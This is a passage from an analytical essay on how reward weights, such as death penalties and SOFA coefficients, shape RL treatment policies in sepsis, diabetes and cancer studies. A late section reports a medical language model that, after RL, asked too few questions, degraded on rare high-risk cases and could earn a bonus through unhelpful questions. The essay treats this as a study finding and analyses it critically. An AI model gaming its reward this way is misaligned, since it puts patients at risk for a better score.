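| Petersen and colleagues, 2018 | Sepsis (simulated) | −250 | +250 | Tissue damage, drug use | None for ±250; other terms scaled to it |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2021 | Sepsis | −15 | +15 | SOFA | Reuse of Raghu's design |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Sepsis | −25 | +25 | SOFA, lactate | Tried several sets of coefficients |
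| Cockrell and colleagues, 2022 | Sepsis (simulated) | −1,000 | +1,000 | Tissue damage, drug use, speed | None for ±1,000; speed term favours quick healing |
| Nambiar and colleagues, 2023 | Sepsis | −1 | +1 | None | Similar to earlier papers |
| Nambiar and colleagues, 2023 | Type 2 diabetes | −4 | None | Blood sugar at target +1, hypoglycaemia −2, complications −4 | Similar to earlier papers |
| Niraula and colleagues, 2023 | Lung and liver cancer | No separate value | Tumour control | Tissue complications | Maximise control, minimise complications |
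| Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026 | Pain in intensive care | −10 | 0 | Worst possible pain −1 | Death should outweigh any relief of pain |

### Which deaths count

Komorowski and colleagues counted deaths within 90 days of the onset of sepsis, Wang and colleagues counted deaths in intensive care, and Nambiar and colleagues counted deaths within 48 hours of the last recorded step. A patient who left intensive care alive and died on an ordinary ward a month after the onset of sepsis would therefore get the worst possible score in Komorowski's system (−100) and the best possible score in Wang's (+25) and Nambiar's (+1).

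Nanayakkara and colleagues excluded patients who died after leaving intensive care. They had no records from after these patients left, so they couldn't treat the last reading as the moment of death, and they weren't willing to count the patients as survivors. Excluding them is more careful than giving them a bonus for survival, but it also discards patients whom poor early treatment may have harmed.

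Their results show a further difficulty with penalising every death alike. For patients close to death, their program consistently recommended vasopressors. Doctors had given them to such patients only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The researchers attributed the difference to a reward based only on the patient's final outcome. Families often decide, after talking to the doctor, to stop extraordinary measures, and the training data did not include those decisions. A reward of −15 for every death counts deaths that followed such decisions as failures, and no other penalty would correct that unless those deaths were identified in the records.

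### What the other terms are worth in deaths

Wang and colleagues subtract 1 for each point by which the SOFA score rises, 0.1 at every step for each point of the current score, and up to 2 for a jump in lactate. Nanayakkara and colleagues subtract 0.125 for a one-point rise and 0.025 for an unchanged score. The reward for survival is 50 higher than the reward for death in the first program and 30 higher in the second. Ignoring discounting, a one-point fall in the SOFA score therefore offsets an increase in the risk of death of 2 percentage points in the first program and about 0.4 in the second.

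The gap is wider for improvements that last. Wang and colleagues cover the first 24 hours in two-hour steps, so if the SOFA score drops by a point in the first step and stays down, the program gains 1 immediately and 0.1 at each of the 11 remaining steps. The total of 2.1 offsets about 4 percentage points of extra risk of death. Lowering SOFA and preventing death usually go together, because patients with less organ failure die less often. When they conflict, the program will choose a treatment that lowers SOFA by one lasting point even if it causes about four extra deaths per hundred patients. A clinician could judge whether that trade-off is reasonable, but could hardly do so from the coefficients −0.1, −1 and −2 alone.

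In the simulation by Cockrell and colleagues, the program receives +1,000 when a patient recovers and −1,000 when a patient dies, but most of the difference in reward between the two outcomes comes from changes in the patient's total damage. At each step the program receives the fall in damage, minus a penalty for the drugs it used. A patient heals when damage drops below 100 and dies when it passes 8,160. Over a whole course, the damage rewards add up to the starting damage minus the final damage. If two patients start with equal damage and one heals while the other dies, their damage rewards therefore differ by about 8,060, and the terminal rewards add another 2,000. Unless the software rescales damage, the terminal rewards supply only about a fifth of the total difference. This probably does little harm here, because damage is what kills patients in this simulator, but it could do a lot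 with a measure less closely tied to death, such as lactate.

Some of the published formulas can't be right as printed. Wang and colleagues' lactate term subtracts the new lactate value from itself, which always gives zero. Cockrell and colleagues wanted to penalise early deaths more than late ones, but they print the reward for death as 0.999^step − 1,000. That starts at −999 and falls towards −1,000, so a late death scores slightly worse. If they meant to multiply the two numbers, the penalty would shrink to 606 after 500 steps and to about 7 after 5,000, and the article equates both step counts with the 21-day limit. Its description of the training procedure gives only a flat −1,000. Their public code should show which version they used, but a doctor reading the article couldn't tell how large the penalty is for a death on day 21.

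### Unexplained and borrowed numbers

Petersen and colleagues give no reason for choosing ±250 specifically. They partly defend the choice by saying that they engineered the reward to guide learning, and that the clinically important result is whether patients live. They therefore judged the finished policy by counting deaths, which fell from 46% without treatment to 0.8% across 500 kinds of simulated patient.

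Researchers working from hospital records can't use that defence, because nobody can count the deaths under a policy that no doctor has followed. Off-policy evaluation usually estimates the policy's return instead, measured in the reward units the designer chose. The arbitrary size of a reward therefore affects both what the program learns and how well it appears to do.

Reusing an earlier paper's numbers makes results easier to compare. If two groups train different algorithms on the same reward function, they can attribute any difference in results to the algorithms. Nambiar and colleagues were testing an algorithm, so they had a good reason to keep their sepsis reward conventional. But reusing a number adds no evidence that it was right, and its effect can change in a new setting. Nambiar and colleagues cite Komorowski's reward as similar to their own. Komorowski's reward expresses the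 same goal but is a hundred times larger. The difference in size matters because Nambiar and colleagues trained with conservative Q-learning, where smaller rewards give the caution term more influence. They tried five strengths of that term, which partly addresses the problem.

Nanayakkara and colleagues dropped lactate, which doctors had rarely measured in their patients, from Raghu's design and called this a minor modification. They also shortened the time step from four hours to one. Their penalty of 0.025 for an unchanged SOFA score therefore adds up to 0.6 over a stable day, compared with 0.15 at four-hour steps. Over ten stable days the difference is 4.5 points, almost a third of the death penalty.

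### Ranking the outcomes

The diabetes reward ranks outcomes by seriousness. At each visit, the program receives +1 if the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, is at or below the target of 7%, −2 for an episode of dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia), and −4 for death or a complication such as heart failure.

Most people would accept that order, but it doesn't determine how large the penalties should be. Penalties of 2 and 40 would keep the same order as 2 and 4 but lead to much more cautious prescribing. With the published numbers, the reward for five visits at target outweighs the penalty for a case of heart failure, and the patients in this study averaged 18 visits each.

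Because death and complications both score −4, an early death can also score better than survival, as with the bad months of chemotherapy. A patient who lives through two more complications loses 8, and needs more than four visits at target to score higher than a patient who dies now and loses 4. Death also lowers a well-controlled patient's total score more than a badly controlled patient's, because the well-controlled patient would have earned a point at each future visit.

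These trade-offs make the totals easy to misread. Nambiar and colleagues estimated an average return of 3.65 for one version of their program and −6.74 for the doctors. They concluded from the reward formula that the program's advice would not, on average, lead to complications or deaths. A positive return doesn't show that, because eight visits at target and one death add up to +4.

Designers could also borrow a ranking from a clinical trial, which names one primary endpoint and several secondary ones. The advantage is that the trial's investigators fixed the order before anyone saw what a program would do with it. But investigators choose a primary endpoint partly because it happens often enough to measure. In a slow disease, a walking test may be the primary endpoint and death a secondary one because few patients die during the trial. A reward function that copied this order would give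 more reward for a better walking test result than for survival.

### Tuning until the policy looks right

Wang and colleagues report in one line that they tried several sets of coefficients and settled on −0.1, −1 and −2. They don't say there why they preferred this set, so it isn't clear whether they were looking for a policy that seemed sensible. Other groups have been more explicit. Riachi and colleagues describe a 2019 program by Cheng and colleagues that decides when to order blood tests for patients with sepsis or kidney failure. It weighs four aims, including gaining useful information and limiting cost, and an adjustable margin sets the priority of each. Cheng and colleagues tuned the margins until the program ordered about as many of each test as the doctors had.

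Designers have a sensible reason to do this, since a program that ordered ten times as many tests would alarm any clinician, often justifiably. But this tuning assumes that the doctors' total was about right. The program can move tests from one patient to another, but it can't show that doctors order too many, because its designers have already fixed the total. Similarly, when designers tune a death penalty until the doses look familiar, their expectation determines the result, which then looks like independent support for that expectation.

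A policy's agreement with doctors can rule out some bad reward weights, but it may not show which of the rest are better. Riachi and colleagues report another 2019 study, in which Yu and others inferred seven reward weights from doctors' decisions about ventilators and sedatives. The policy trained on those weights matched the doctors' sedative doses 54.2% of the time. A policy trained on seven equal weights matched them 53.5% of the time, although the two sets of weights were very different. Policies trained on random weights agreed with the doctors much less.

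Tuning is easier to defend if the designers state the criterion beforehand and test the final policy on patients whose records weren't used for tuning. Publishing the policies from the rejected settings would help too, since readers could see how much the choice of setting mattered.

### Rewards with no visible weight

Peng and colleagues avoided a penalty for death partly because of the credit assignment problem, and partly because they couldn't reliably evaluate policies on mortality itself. They instead rewarded each fall in the predicted risk of death, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of dying and the chance of surviving). They preferred log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly narrow range.

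That choice changes the goal, because a rise in risk from 1% to 2% moves the log-odds by 0.70, about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. The reward therefore penalizes one extra death per hundred patients at 1% risk about as heavily as 17 extra deaths per hundred patients at 50% risk. The program can even choose the more dangerous of two treatments. Suppose one treatment reliably leaves a patient with a 10% risk of death, while another leaves her with either 1% or 30%, with equal probability. The second has a higher average risk, 15.5%, but its average log-odds are lower (−2.7 against −2.2), so it receives the higher reward. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they used "a very specific reward structure" and leave to future work the design of rewards that experts can check and that accurately convey clinical goals.

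Raising a radiotherapy dose makes the tumour more likely to stop growing, but also makes damage to healthy tissue more likely. Planners often combine the two by multiplying the probability of tumour control by the probability of avoiding complications. The product needs no explicit weights, but it still favours some trade-offs over others. For example, a dose that gives 60% control and 10% complications scores 0.54, while a higher dose that gives 75% control and 30% complications scores 0.525. Choosing the lower dose spares 20 patients in a hundred a complication but leaves 15 more with an uncontrolled tumour. If an uncontrolled tumour were twice as bad as a complication, the higher dose would be better.

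Niraula and colleagues make a judgement of this kind when they score their program's advice. They count only tumour control without complications as a good outcome. If a patient had a complication and the tumour kept growing, they mark a lower dose as the better recommendation, although they assume that a lower dose makes control less likely. By this scheme, the program improved on 74% of the bad decisions for lung cancer and 30% of those for liver cancer. An oncologist who cared more about stopping the tumour would mark some of the recommendations differently.

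### Should survival earn as much as death costs?

Every sepsis program in the table with a fixed death penalty gives survival a reward of the same size. The cancer study penalised a death four times as heavily as it rewarded a cure. If every patient either survives or dies, and rewards are not discounted, only the gap between the two numbers matters, so +15 and −15 have the same effect as +5 and −25, because both gaps are 30. A designer who wants the program to accept less risk of death in exchange for a better SOFA score can increase either the survival reward or the death penalty.

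Using equal values for the reward for healing and the penalty for death matters when some patients neither recover nor die. Petersen and colleagues gave no terminal reward to patients who were still ill at the cut-off, which places them halfway between healing and death. If we ignore discounting and the other reward terms, a drastic treatment that either cures or kills then needs a 50% chance of cure to be worthwhile, compared with 80% under the cancer study's numbers. Anyone who thinks that being alive and still ill is closer to recovery than to death should therefore penalise death more than they reward recovery.

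Cockrell and colleagues also had patients in this third group. Without treatment, all of their simulated patients had recovered or died by day 21. With treatment, some were still ill, apparently because the program was keeping alive patients who would otherwise have died. During training, the terminal reward for all of these patients was halfway between the rewards for recovery and death. In the final results, the researchers counted those with little remaining damage as recovered and grouped the rest with the dead.

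Equal rewards and penalties make a program's estimates easier to read. With +15 for survival and −15 for death, and ignoring discounting and the small intermediate rewards, a value of 0 means an even chance of survival and a value of 5 means a two-in-three chance. Nanayakkara and colleagues used 5 as an arbitrary line between safer and riskier conditions, and 89% of the conditions in their data were at or above it. Deaths were rare in their data, so they trained the program on deaths, and the hours before them, more often than they occurred. This makes death look more likely than it is and can increase its influence on the learned values, even though the penalty is still −15. They acknowledge the bias and report that their main findings on vasopressors held under ordinary random sampling.

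Riachi and colleagues focus on whether the reward should include anything besides survival. They consider plain survival rewards simpler and "less prone to misspecification" than rewards that use the SOFA score, because the designer doesn't have to assume that a falling score means the patient is recovering, or decide how much weight to give the score relative to survival. Wang and colleagues had to choose three coefficients as well as a terminal reward, whereas Komorowski and colleagues needed no coefficients. The drawback of survival rewards is that they give a sparse signal, which led Peng and colleagues to abandon mortality as the reward.

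For sepsis, the argument for rewarding survival alone is fairly strong, because the main question over the following weeks is whether the patient lives. The designer still has to decide which deaths count and how to handle cases where the family stops treatment, but doctors can discuss those questions without knowing any machine learning. The argument is much weaker for diabetes and many cancers, because patients may live for years with the effects of their treatment, and a reward for survival alone would leave out most of what they want from it.

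## Simulated patients: what the weights do to dosing

With simulated patients, researchers can change one number in a reward function, retrain the program and see which doses change. The same issue arises in optimal control, an older branch of mathematics, where researchers write equations for how a tumour responds to a drug, then solve for the dose schedule with the lowest total cost, counting both the tumour and the drug. The cost formula works like a reward function with the signs reversed, and its shape can matter as much as its size. Zhao and colleagues reviewed this work before building their own simulator.

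Suppose two reward functions both subtract 1 for a full dose. In the first, the penalty is proportional to the dose D, measured as a fraction of a full dose, so half a dose has a penalty of 0.5. In the second, the penalty is D², so half a dose has a penalty of 0.25. Early in treatment, a full dose brings a benefit of 1.2, and smaller doses bring proportionally less. The net benefit is 1.2D − D under the first function, which is highest at a full dose, and 1.2D − D² under the second, which is highest at a dose of 0.6. Later, the tumour is smaller and the benefit of a full dose drops to 0.8. The best dose is then zero under the first function and 0.4 under the second.

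With the linear penalty, the patient's dose goes from the maximum to zero, while with the squared penalty it goes from 0.6 to 0.4. The drug, the tumour and the penalty for a full dose are the same in both cases, and only the way harm accumulates differs. Two half doses do as much harm as one full dose under the linear penalty, but half as much under the squared one. A designer who squares the dose because the equations are easier to solve is therefore making an assumption about toxicity that toxicologists could investigate.

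### The simulator behind −60

Zhao and colleagues set out their whole simulator in the first author's dissertation, also from 2009. It follows two quantities from month to month, toxicity (W) and tumour size (M). With D for the dose, and W₀ and M₀ for the values at the start of treatment, the monthly changes are:

- change in toxicity = 0.1 × max(M, M₀) + 1.2 × (D − 0.5)
- change in tumour size = 0.15 × max(W, W₀) − 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

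A dose of 0.5 is neutral. Higher doses shrink the tumour and add toxicity, and lower doses do the reverse. A large tumour also makes the patient feel worse, and poor health helps the tumour grow. Once the tumour reaches zero, it never comes back.

The simulated patient may die in any month. The logarithm of the hazard, or rate of dying, is μ₀ + W + M, so a one-unit rise in toxicity (W) increases the hazard as much as a one-unit rise in tumour size (M). *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) reused the simulator and gives the constant μ₀ as −4. With this value, a patient has about a 13% chance of dying in the month when W + M is 2, and a 63% chance when it is 4.

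In the equations, the drug term adds to toxicity exactly what it takes from the tumour, and the hazard depends only on the sum of the two. Unless the tumour vanishes this month, every dose from 0 to 1 therefore leaves the patient with the same risk of dying this month, which the dissertation doesn't discuss. The dose affects survival only later, mainly by curing the patient, after which the doctor can stop the drug and let toxicity fall.

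Each of the 1,000 training patients started with random values between 0 and 2 for toxicity and tumour size. The first monthly dose was random between 0.5 and 1, so that everyone got some treatment, and the other five were random between 0 and 1. The researchers then fitted the Q-values with two regression methods (support vector regression and an ensemble of randomized decision trees) and tested the resulting policies on 200 new patients.

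### The whole reward function

| What happened during the month | Reward |
|---|---|
| The patient died | −60, and nothing else |
| Toxicity fell by 0.5 or more | +5 |
| Toxicity rose by 0.5 or more | −5 |
| The tumour reached zero | +15 |
| The tumour shrank by 0.5 or more but remained | +5 |
| The tumour grew by 0.5 or more | −5 |

Smaller changes receive a reward of zero. The researchers explain that overall survival is the primary endpoint of most phase III trials (the large trials that precede a drug's approval), which "is why we put −60 as a high penalty". This supports a large penalty, but it would support −40 or −200 equally well. They describe +15 only as a relatively high bonus.

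The largest penalty for a month the patient survives is 10 points, 5 for toxicity and 5 for the tumour. Six such months total −60, the same as dying in the first month.

Six such months can't happen in this simulator, though. In such a month, toxicity and tumour size each rise by at least 0.5, so their sum rises by at least 1. For the sickest possible new patient, with both at 2, the sum rises by only 0.5 in the first month. If that patient gets a full dose every month, the monthly rise first reaches 1 in month six. The lowest total a survivor can have is therefore −35. With a different tumour model or a longer course, the coincidence at −60 would start to matter.

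The four 5-point scores are also linked. If the tumour shrinks by half a point in a month without vanishing, the drug must have added at least half a point of toxicity, because the same term appears in both equations. The +5 for shrinking the tumour therefore always comes with a −5 for toxicity. Likewise, while a tumour remains, toxicity can fall by half a point only if the tumour grows by half a point. The best possible total for a month in which the tumour remains is therefore 0.

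This balance depends on the two weights being equal. If shrinkage earned +6, the program would gain a point, rather than zero, each time it gave a nearly full dose to a patient whose toxicity was still low. This effect would be hard to see from the list of weights alone.

The dissertation's text doesn't settle whether the program gave the cure bonus once per patient or in every tumour-free month. It describes a bonus for a cured patient, which suggests a single award, and the calculation that four cures offset one death assumes this. But the printed formula gives +15 in any month that ends with no tumour, and the simulated course continues after a cure. Under that formula, a cure in month three would earn +15 four times, or +60, enough to offset a death on its own. A patient cured in the first month who died in the sixth would finish with a total above zero, higher than that of any uncured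 survivor.

### One patient's doses

The dissertation follows one test patient with a starting toxicity of 0.30 and a tumour size of 1.05. The learned doses were 1.00, 0.74, 1.00, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. Putting them through the printed equations gives this course:

| Month | Dose | Toxicity at end | Tumour at end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.50 | −5 + 5 = 0 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.40 | 0.36 | 0 |
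| 3 | 1.00 | 2.10 | 0 | −5 + 15 = 10 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.66 | 0 | 0, or 15 if the bonus repeats |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.17 | 0 | 0, or 15 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0 | 0, or 15 |

In broad terms, the program's dosing is medically sensible, since it treats aggressively until the tumour is gone and then stops. With the hazard constant at −4, this patient has about a 59% chance of surviving the six months, compared with about 42% on a steady dose of 0.5. The risk in the first month is the same on both schedules, and almost all of the gain comes after the cure.

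Some details of the dosing follow from where the designers set the reward thresholds. In month one, the full dose scored 0 and a dose of 0.82 would have too, but 0.90 would have scored −5 because it would have raised toxicity by more than half a point without shrinking the tumour by half a point. In month two, the penalty for toxicity starts at a dose of about 0.83, and the program chose 0.74. In month three, only a dose of 0.97 or more could eliminate the tumour, and the program chose 1.00.

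Toxicity then fell by 0.45 in month four and 0.48 in each of the next two months, so this patient never earned the +5 for easing toxicity. Stopping the drug would not have helped, because the fall would still have been just short of the 0.5 required. No patient whose starting tumour is larger than 1 can earn that reward, so for half of the simulated patients the weight on recovery from toxicity is in effect zero.

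### How well the learned policy did

Zhao and colleagues compared their policies with ten constant doses, from 0.1 to 1.0. These are the averages after six months for some of them, with the policy from support vector regression in the last row:

| Treatment | Toxicity | Tumour size | Sum | Six-month survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1 | −0.411 | 4.737 | 4.326 | 0.240 |
| Constant 0.4 | 1.217 | 2.654 | 3.870 | 0.377 |
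| Constant 0.8 | 3.705 | 0.812 | 4.517 | 0.189 |
| Constant 1.0 | 5.141 | 0.257 | 5.397 | 0.003 |
| Learned policy | 1.276 | 1.993 | 3.269 | 0.442 |

The learned policy had the highest survival, 6.5 percentage points above the best constant dose, and the lowest sum of toxicity and tumour size. The policy from randomized trees did about as well, with survival of 0.441. Some constant doses did better on toxicity alone or tumour size alone.

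The survival result is the stronger of the two because it doesn't use the reward weights. Its weakness is the comparison with constant doses, which keep exposing patients to toxicity after their tumours have gone, so any policy that stops at a cure has an advantage. A fairer comparison would have been with a simple rule such as "give 0.7 until the tumour disappears, then nothing". The result shows that adapting the dose helps, but not how much of the benefit required a learning program.

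Adding toxicity to tumour size gives a point of each equal weight. If the tumour counted for slightly more than twice as much as toxicity, a constant dose of 0.8 would beat the learned policy. If toxicity counted for more than about 1.6 times as much as the tumour, a constant dose of 0.1 would beat it. Between those limits, the policy beats all ten constant doses. The range is fairly wide, but patients may well disagree by more than a factor of two about how to trade a smaller tumour against feeling ill.

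Every result in the chapter on this trial comes from one set of rewards. There are no runs with the death penalty at −30 or −120 for comparison, so the experiment that made −60 well known doesn't show what effect that value had. The simulator's equations suggest that the death penalty and the cure bonus mostly favour the same doses, because the dose affects this month's risk of death only if it cures the patient, and a cure improves later survival. They conflict in patients whose tumours are too large to cure in time, because high doses raise toxicity without any benefit. In this simulator, the penalty could perhaps be changed a good deal without changing most patients' doses. That wouldn't carry over to a drug that can kill the patient in the month she takes it.

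### The objection, and a simpler reward

Cheng and colleagues counted four thresholds and eight scores, including the zeros, that the designers had to choose. They argue that in medicine such a reward function is extremely hard to specify and will always be open to debate, and they call −60 "a rather arbitrary number". They also write that Zhao's team had noticed how strongly these quantities influence the results. The dissertation makes general remarks to that effect, such as that the choice of reward function plays a crucial role, but includes no comparison to support them. Cheng and colleagues went on to rank treatments without combining the outcomes into a single number.

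Their count is right and may even understate the problem. The thresholds got less attention than −60, yet in the patient above they determined which doses scored 0 and which scored −5. Still, the arbitrary choice of −60 would make no practical difference if every death penalty from −40 to −200 led to the same doses. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this either, because their method has no death penalty to vary.

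In the dissertation's next chapter, on advanced lung cancer, Zhao calls the earlier rewards "simplistic integer numbers" and replaces them with overall survival, the time from the start of treatment to death. Zhao justifies this choice by calling survival arguably the most crucial outcome, while granting that quality of life matters too. The program chooses a first drug, a second drug and when to start the second.

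With survival time as the reward, death needs no penalty because it stops the patient from accumulating more months. The designer no longer has to choose eight scores. But the new reward function ignores side effects unless they shorten life. A drug that adds a week of survival and causes two months of severe nausea would score higher than one that does neither. This omission is serious in advanced lung cancer, because the dissertation describes chemotherapy for it as noncurative and puts median survival at 8 to 10 months. The program also assigns the same value to an even chance of 4 or 16 months as to a certain 10.

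Survival time is also harder to use in practice because some patients are still alive when a trial ends, or leave it early, so researchers know only that they survived at least until then. Zhao and colleagues had to modify their regression method to learn from these incomplete records. The earlier monthly scores avoided this problem because each month's reward was available at the end of the month.

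### A price on every dose

In other simulation studies, researchers have deliberately varied a weight. Yauney and Shah (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards for Chemotherapy and Clinical Trial Dosing Regimen Selection*, simulated slow-growing brain tumours using an existing model fitted to real patients. The simulator predicts the tumour's average diameter under treatment with either the drug temozolomide or a three-drug combination called PCV, but it doesn't include death.

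At each step, the program received one point for each unit the diameter shrank, minus a penalty for any dose. At the end, it received ten times the total shrinkage. The researchers trained it with no penalty, a small one and a large one. For temozolomide, the small penalty was 1 and the large one was 5.

In one version, all 50 simulated patients had to follow the same schedule, with a full dose or none each month:

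| Penalty per dose | Doses given, out of 30 | Average reduction in diameter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 62% |
| 1 | 9 | 54% |
| 5 | 5 | 46% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed 20 doses, but raising it from 1 to 5 removed only 4 more, because extra doses add less and less benefit. Five well-spaced doses achieve a 46% reduction, and another four add 8 percentage points. The last twenty together add only another 8, so even a small penalty eliminated them. A designer who tested only penalties of 1 and 5 might conclude that the schedule hardly depends on the penalty.

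With PCV, by contrast, a penalty of 1 changed nothing when the program dosed patients individually, with a full dose or none, and average shrinkage stayed at 21.4%. Yauney and Shah suggest that each PCV cycle matters more because there are only six. But when all patients had to share a schedule, the same penalty cut the number of cycles from six to four and the shrinkage from 19% to 13%. So the effect of the penalty depended on the drug and on whether the program dosed patients individually.

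According to the researchers, each penalty corresponds to the shrinkage needed to make a dose worthwhile, which holds if only the immediate reward is counted. Lasting shrinkage also earns the final reward, so without discounting each lasting unit is worth a total of about 11 points, and the shrinkage needed to offset a penalty of 5 is less than half a unit per dose. Strong discounting would reduce the final reward and raise the required shrinkage back towards 5 units.

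Averages also hid some bad outcomes. On the five-dose schedule, one patient's tumour grew by 6%, although monthly doses would have shrunk it by 70%. In five of the experiments with penalties, between 1 and 14 of the 50 patients had tumours that grew but would have shrunk under the standard schedule. The reward function does not score growth as worse than a lack of shrinkage, so the program could offset one patient's growing tumour with doses saved on others.

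Factors other than the weight also affect the results. When the program could choose among four doses of temozolomide for each patient separately, the large penalty cut average tumor shrinkage to 7%, compared with 46% for a shared schedule using the same four doses. The program could have given every patient the shared schedule, so such a wide gap may come partly from incomplete training.

### Radiotherapy: the algorithm outweighs the weight

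Moreau, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Fractioning Automation*, simulated a tumour growing among healthy cells on a grid and trained programs to choose the radiation dose for each session. They used two reward functions. In the first, killing one healthy cell cancels the reward for killing five cancer cells. The second also subtracts the dose in gray divided by 200. The researchers added this term because the simulation leaves out the long-term effects of radiation.

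A failed treatment scores −1 and a successful one up to +0.5, so the gap between them is about 1.5. Each gray of radiation subtracts 0.005. Ignoring discounting, a 3-gray reduction in dose therefore offsets one percentage point of extra failure risk under the second reward function. No oncologist set this trade-off, and one could dispute it. The researchers report that they chose the constants by experiment because these values made the algorithms more stable.

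Each reward function was used to train two algorithms. The first, a deep Q-network (DQN), chooses from a fixed list of doses. The second, DDPG, can choose any dose between 1 and 5 gray and also sets the wait before the next session, from 12 to 72 hours.

| Algorithm | Dose term in reward? | Total dose (gray) | Sessions | Duration (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | 35.6 | 10.9 | 262 |
| DQN | Yes | 32.1 | 8.2 | 196 |
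| DDPG | No | 38.5 | 35.1 | 421 |
| DDPG | Yes | 39.4 | 38.1 | 457 |

All four policies destroyed the tumour in every test. With the first algorithm, penalising radiation in the reward reduced the total dose by about a tenth. With the second, the total dose rose slightly, and the program gave about 1 gray every 12 hours with or without the penalty. These were the smallest dose and shortest wait the researchers allowed. Moreau and colleagues suggest that a wider range of options might lead to different treatments, so these limits may have fixed the schedule and left the reward weight with little effect.

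Changing the algorithm had a far larger effect than changing the reward, increasing the number of sessions from about 8 to 38 under the same reward function. That function may hardly distinguish between the two schedules, since a difference of 7 gray changes the reward by less than 0.04, compared with a penalty of 1.5 for failure. A policy can therefore appear to reflect the designer's priorities even when the reward function gives a completely different policy almost the same score.

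In a simpler version of the simulation, without a grid, the dose term reduced total radiation by only 8% but changed the dosing schedule. Without the term, the program started with three high doses and then lowered the dose. With it, the program always started at the minimum dose of 1 gray and later settled at around 2. The schedule matters clinically because patients may tolerate one large dose worse than several small ones. The simulation can't show which schedule patients would tolerate better, because it leaves out nausea and difficulty swallowing and overestimates how well healthy tissue recovers.

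### Paying for questions

Murphy and Saenz (2026) applied the same kind of reward to asking questions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, they trained a small medical language model to question a simulated patient and then commit to a decision. The three tasks were diagnosing chest or abdominal pain, reviewing a repeat prescription, and setting the intensity of blood-thinning treatment. The terminal reward comes from a *utility matrix*, a table with a score for each decision in each true condition, and each question subtracts 0.03 from the total reward.

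In one simulated emergency, the ideal policy asks four questions, orders emergency treatment and scores 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question, admitted the patient to hospital and scored 0.17. Each question lowered the score by 0.03, so the utility matrix assigned 0.95 to emergency treatment and 0.20 to admission. That difference equals the penalty for 25 questions, but the model most often stopped three questions short of the ideal policy.

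Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, so they could calculate the optimal policy for their reward function exactly. In the diagnosis task, that policy asks 3.9 questions on average. The model asked 2.5 before reinforcement learning and 1.8 after it, while its average score rose from 0.251 to 0.285. Since the optimal policy asks more questions than the trained model did, the training was at least partly responsible for the model asking too few. Researchers working from hospital records can rarely tell whether a policy's flaws come from the reward function or the training. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had a similar advantage with their insulin simulator, because they knew the true reward.

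Rare emergencies make the problem worse. In the prescription task, a model that had first learned from good examples scored 0.195 on high-risk cases. Reinforcement learning cut that to 0.032, yet the average over all cases rose from 0.318 to 0.431. Only 7 of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the loss on them lowered the average by about 0.02, and asking fewer questions in other cases more than made up for it. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from a single training run with few emergencies (the diagnosis task had just two). But for any rare outcome, a penalty's effect on the average depends on its size multiplied by how often the outcome occurs, so even a penalty that looks enormous can have little effect on training if deaths are uncommon.

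The researchers varied a bonus, given only during training, for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition, and kept the utilities fixed. In the blood-thinner task, they calculated that a useful question would offset its penalty once the weight on this bonus reached about 0.09. With weights of 0, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.2, the model asked 1.4, 1.2, 2.7 and 4.1 questions on average. The jump between 0.03 and 0.1 matches the calculation.

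More questions didn't produce better decisions there. At a bonus weight of 0.1, the model asked nearly as many questions as the ideal policy, but its average score without the bonus was −0.036, compared with −0.012 when it had trained with no bonus. The bonus rewards any reduction in uncertainty, even one that has no bearing on the treatment, so the model can earn it by asking unhelpful questions. These results come from one training run per weight.

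### Value choices inside the equations

In the cancer simulator, the hazard gives equal weight to toxicity and tumour size. This is an assumption about biology, but it affects doses in much the same way as a reward weight. If toxicity counted twice as much towards the risk of death, a full dose in the first month would give the patient in the dose table a 20% risk of dying that month, against 12% for a dose of 0.5. With the death penalty still at −60, the expected penalty would be about 5 points larger for the full dose, whereas under the original equations it was the same for both doses. A coefficient in the hazard could therefore override a committee's decision about the death penalty, even if the committee never saw that coefficient.

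Zhao and colleagues wanted a generic, plausible disease for testing a method, and their simulator served that purpose. They didn't claim that its coefficients described a particular cancer. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, a review of the field, lists reliable simulators, careful off-policy evaluation and clinical validation as the conditions for using programs like these with patients.

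Simulator designers also choose which harms to leave out. The brain-tumour simulator doesn't model toxicity and the radiotherapy simulator doesn't model late side effects, so both use a penalty on the dose to stand in for the missing harm. Raising the penalty reliably reduces treatment in some of these experiments, but the simulators don't include the benefit to patients of avoiding that harm. They can therefore show how many doses a given penalty removes and how that affects the tumour, but not whether the penalty is too high or too low.

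## Hospital records: what happens when the reward is changed

Hospital records include the side effects that simulators leave out, but they can't show how patients would have done on doses their doctors didn't give. Most studies therefore report how much the recommended doses changed with the reward, and have much weaker evidence on whether patients would have benefited.

Comparing policies trained with different rewards is informative only if the patients, the algorithm and the amount of training stay the same. Researchers also need a control, because a neural network starts training from random numbers and two runs with the same reward function can produce different policies. They can attribute a change in doses to the reward only if it is larger than the change from using a new random starting point, or *seed*.

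### Survival time against organ function

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) varies the reward and the random seed, using the records of 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The program chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every hour, for up to 72 hours. The first reward tested was the short-term reward of Peng and colleagues, which is positive when the log-odds of death fall.

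They then tried a long-term reward, a utility for the whole stay that uses four quantities:

- H, the number of hours the patient survived after admission;
- S, which is 1 if the patient lived for more than a year and 0 otherwise;
- Y, the SOFA score at the end of the stay;
- M, the worst possible SOFA score.

A constant, C, sets the balance between survival time and the final SOFA score. Only survival time matters when C is large, but a small C gives the final SOFA score a lot of weight for patients who live longer than a year. Choosing C therefore means judging how much good organ function at the end of a stay is worth compared with a longer life.

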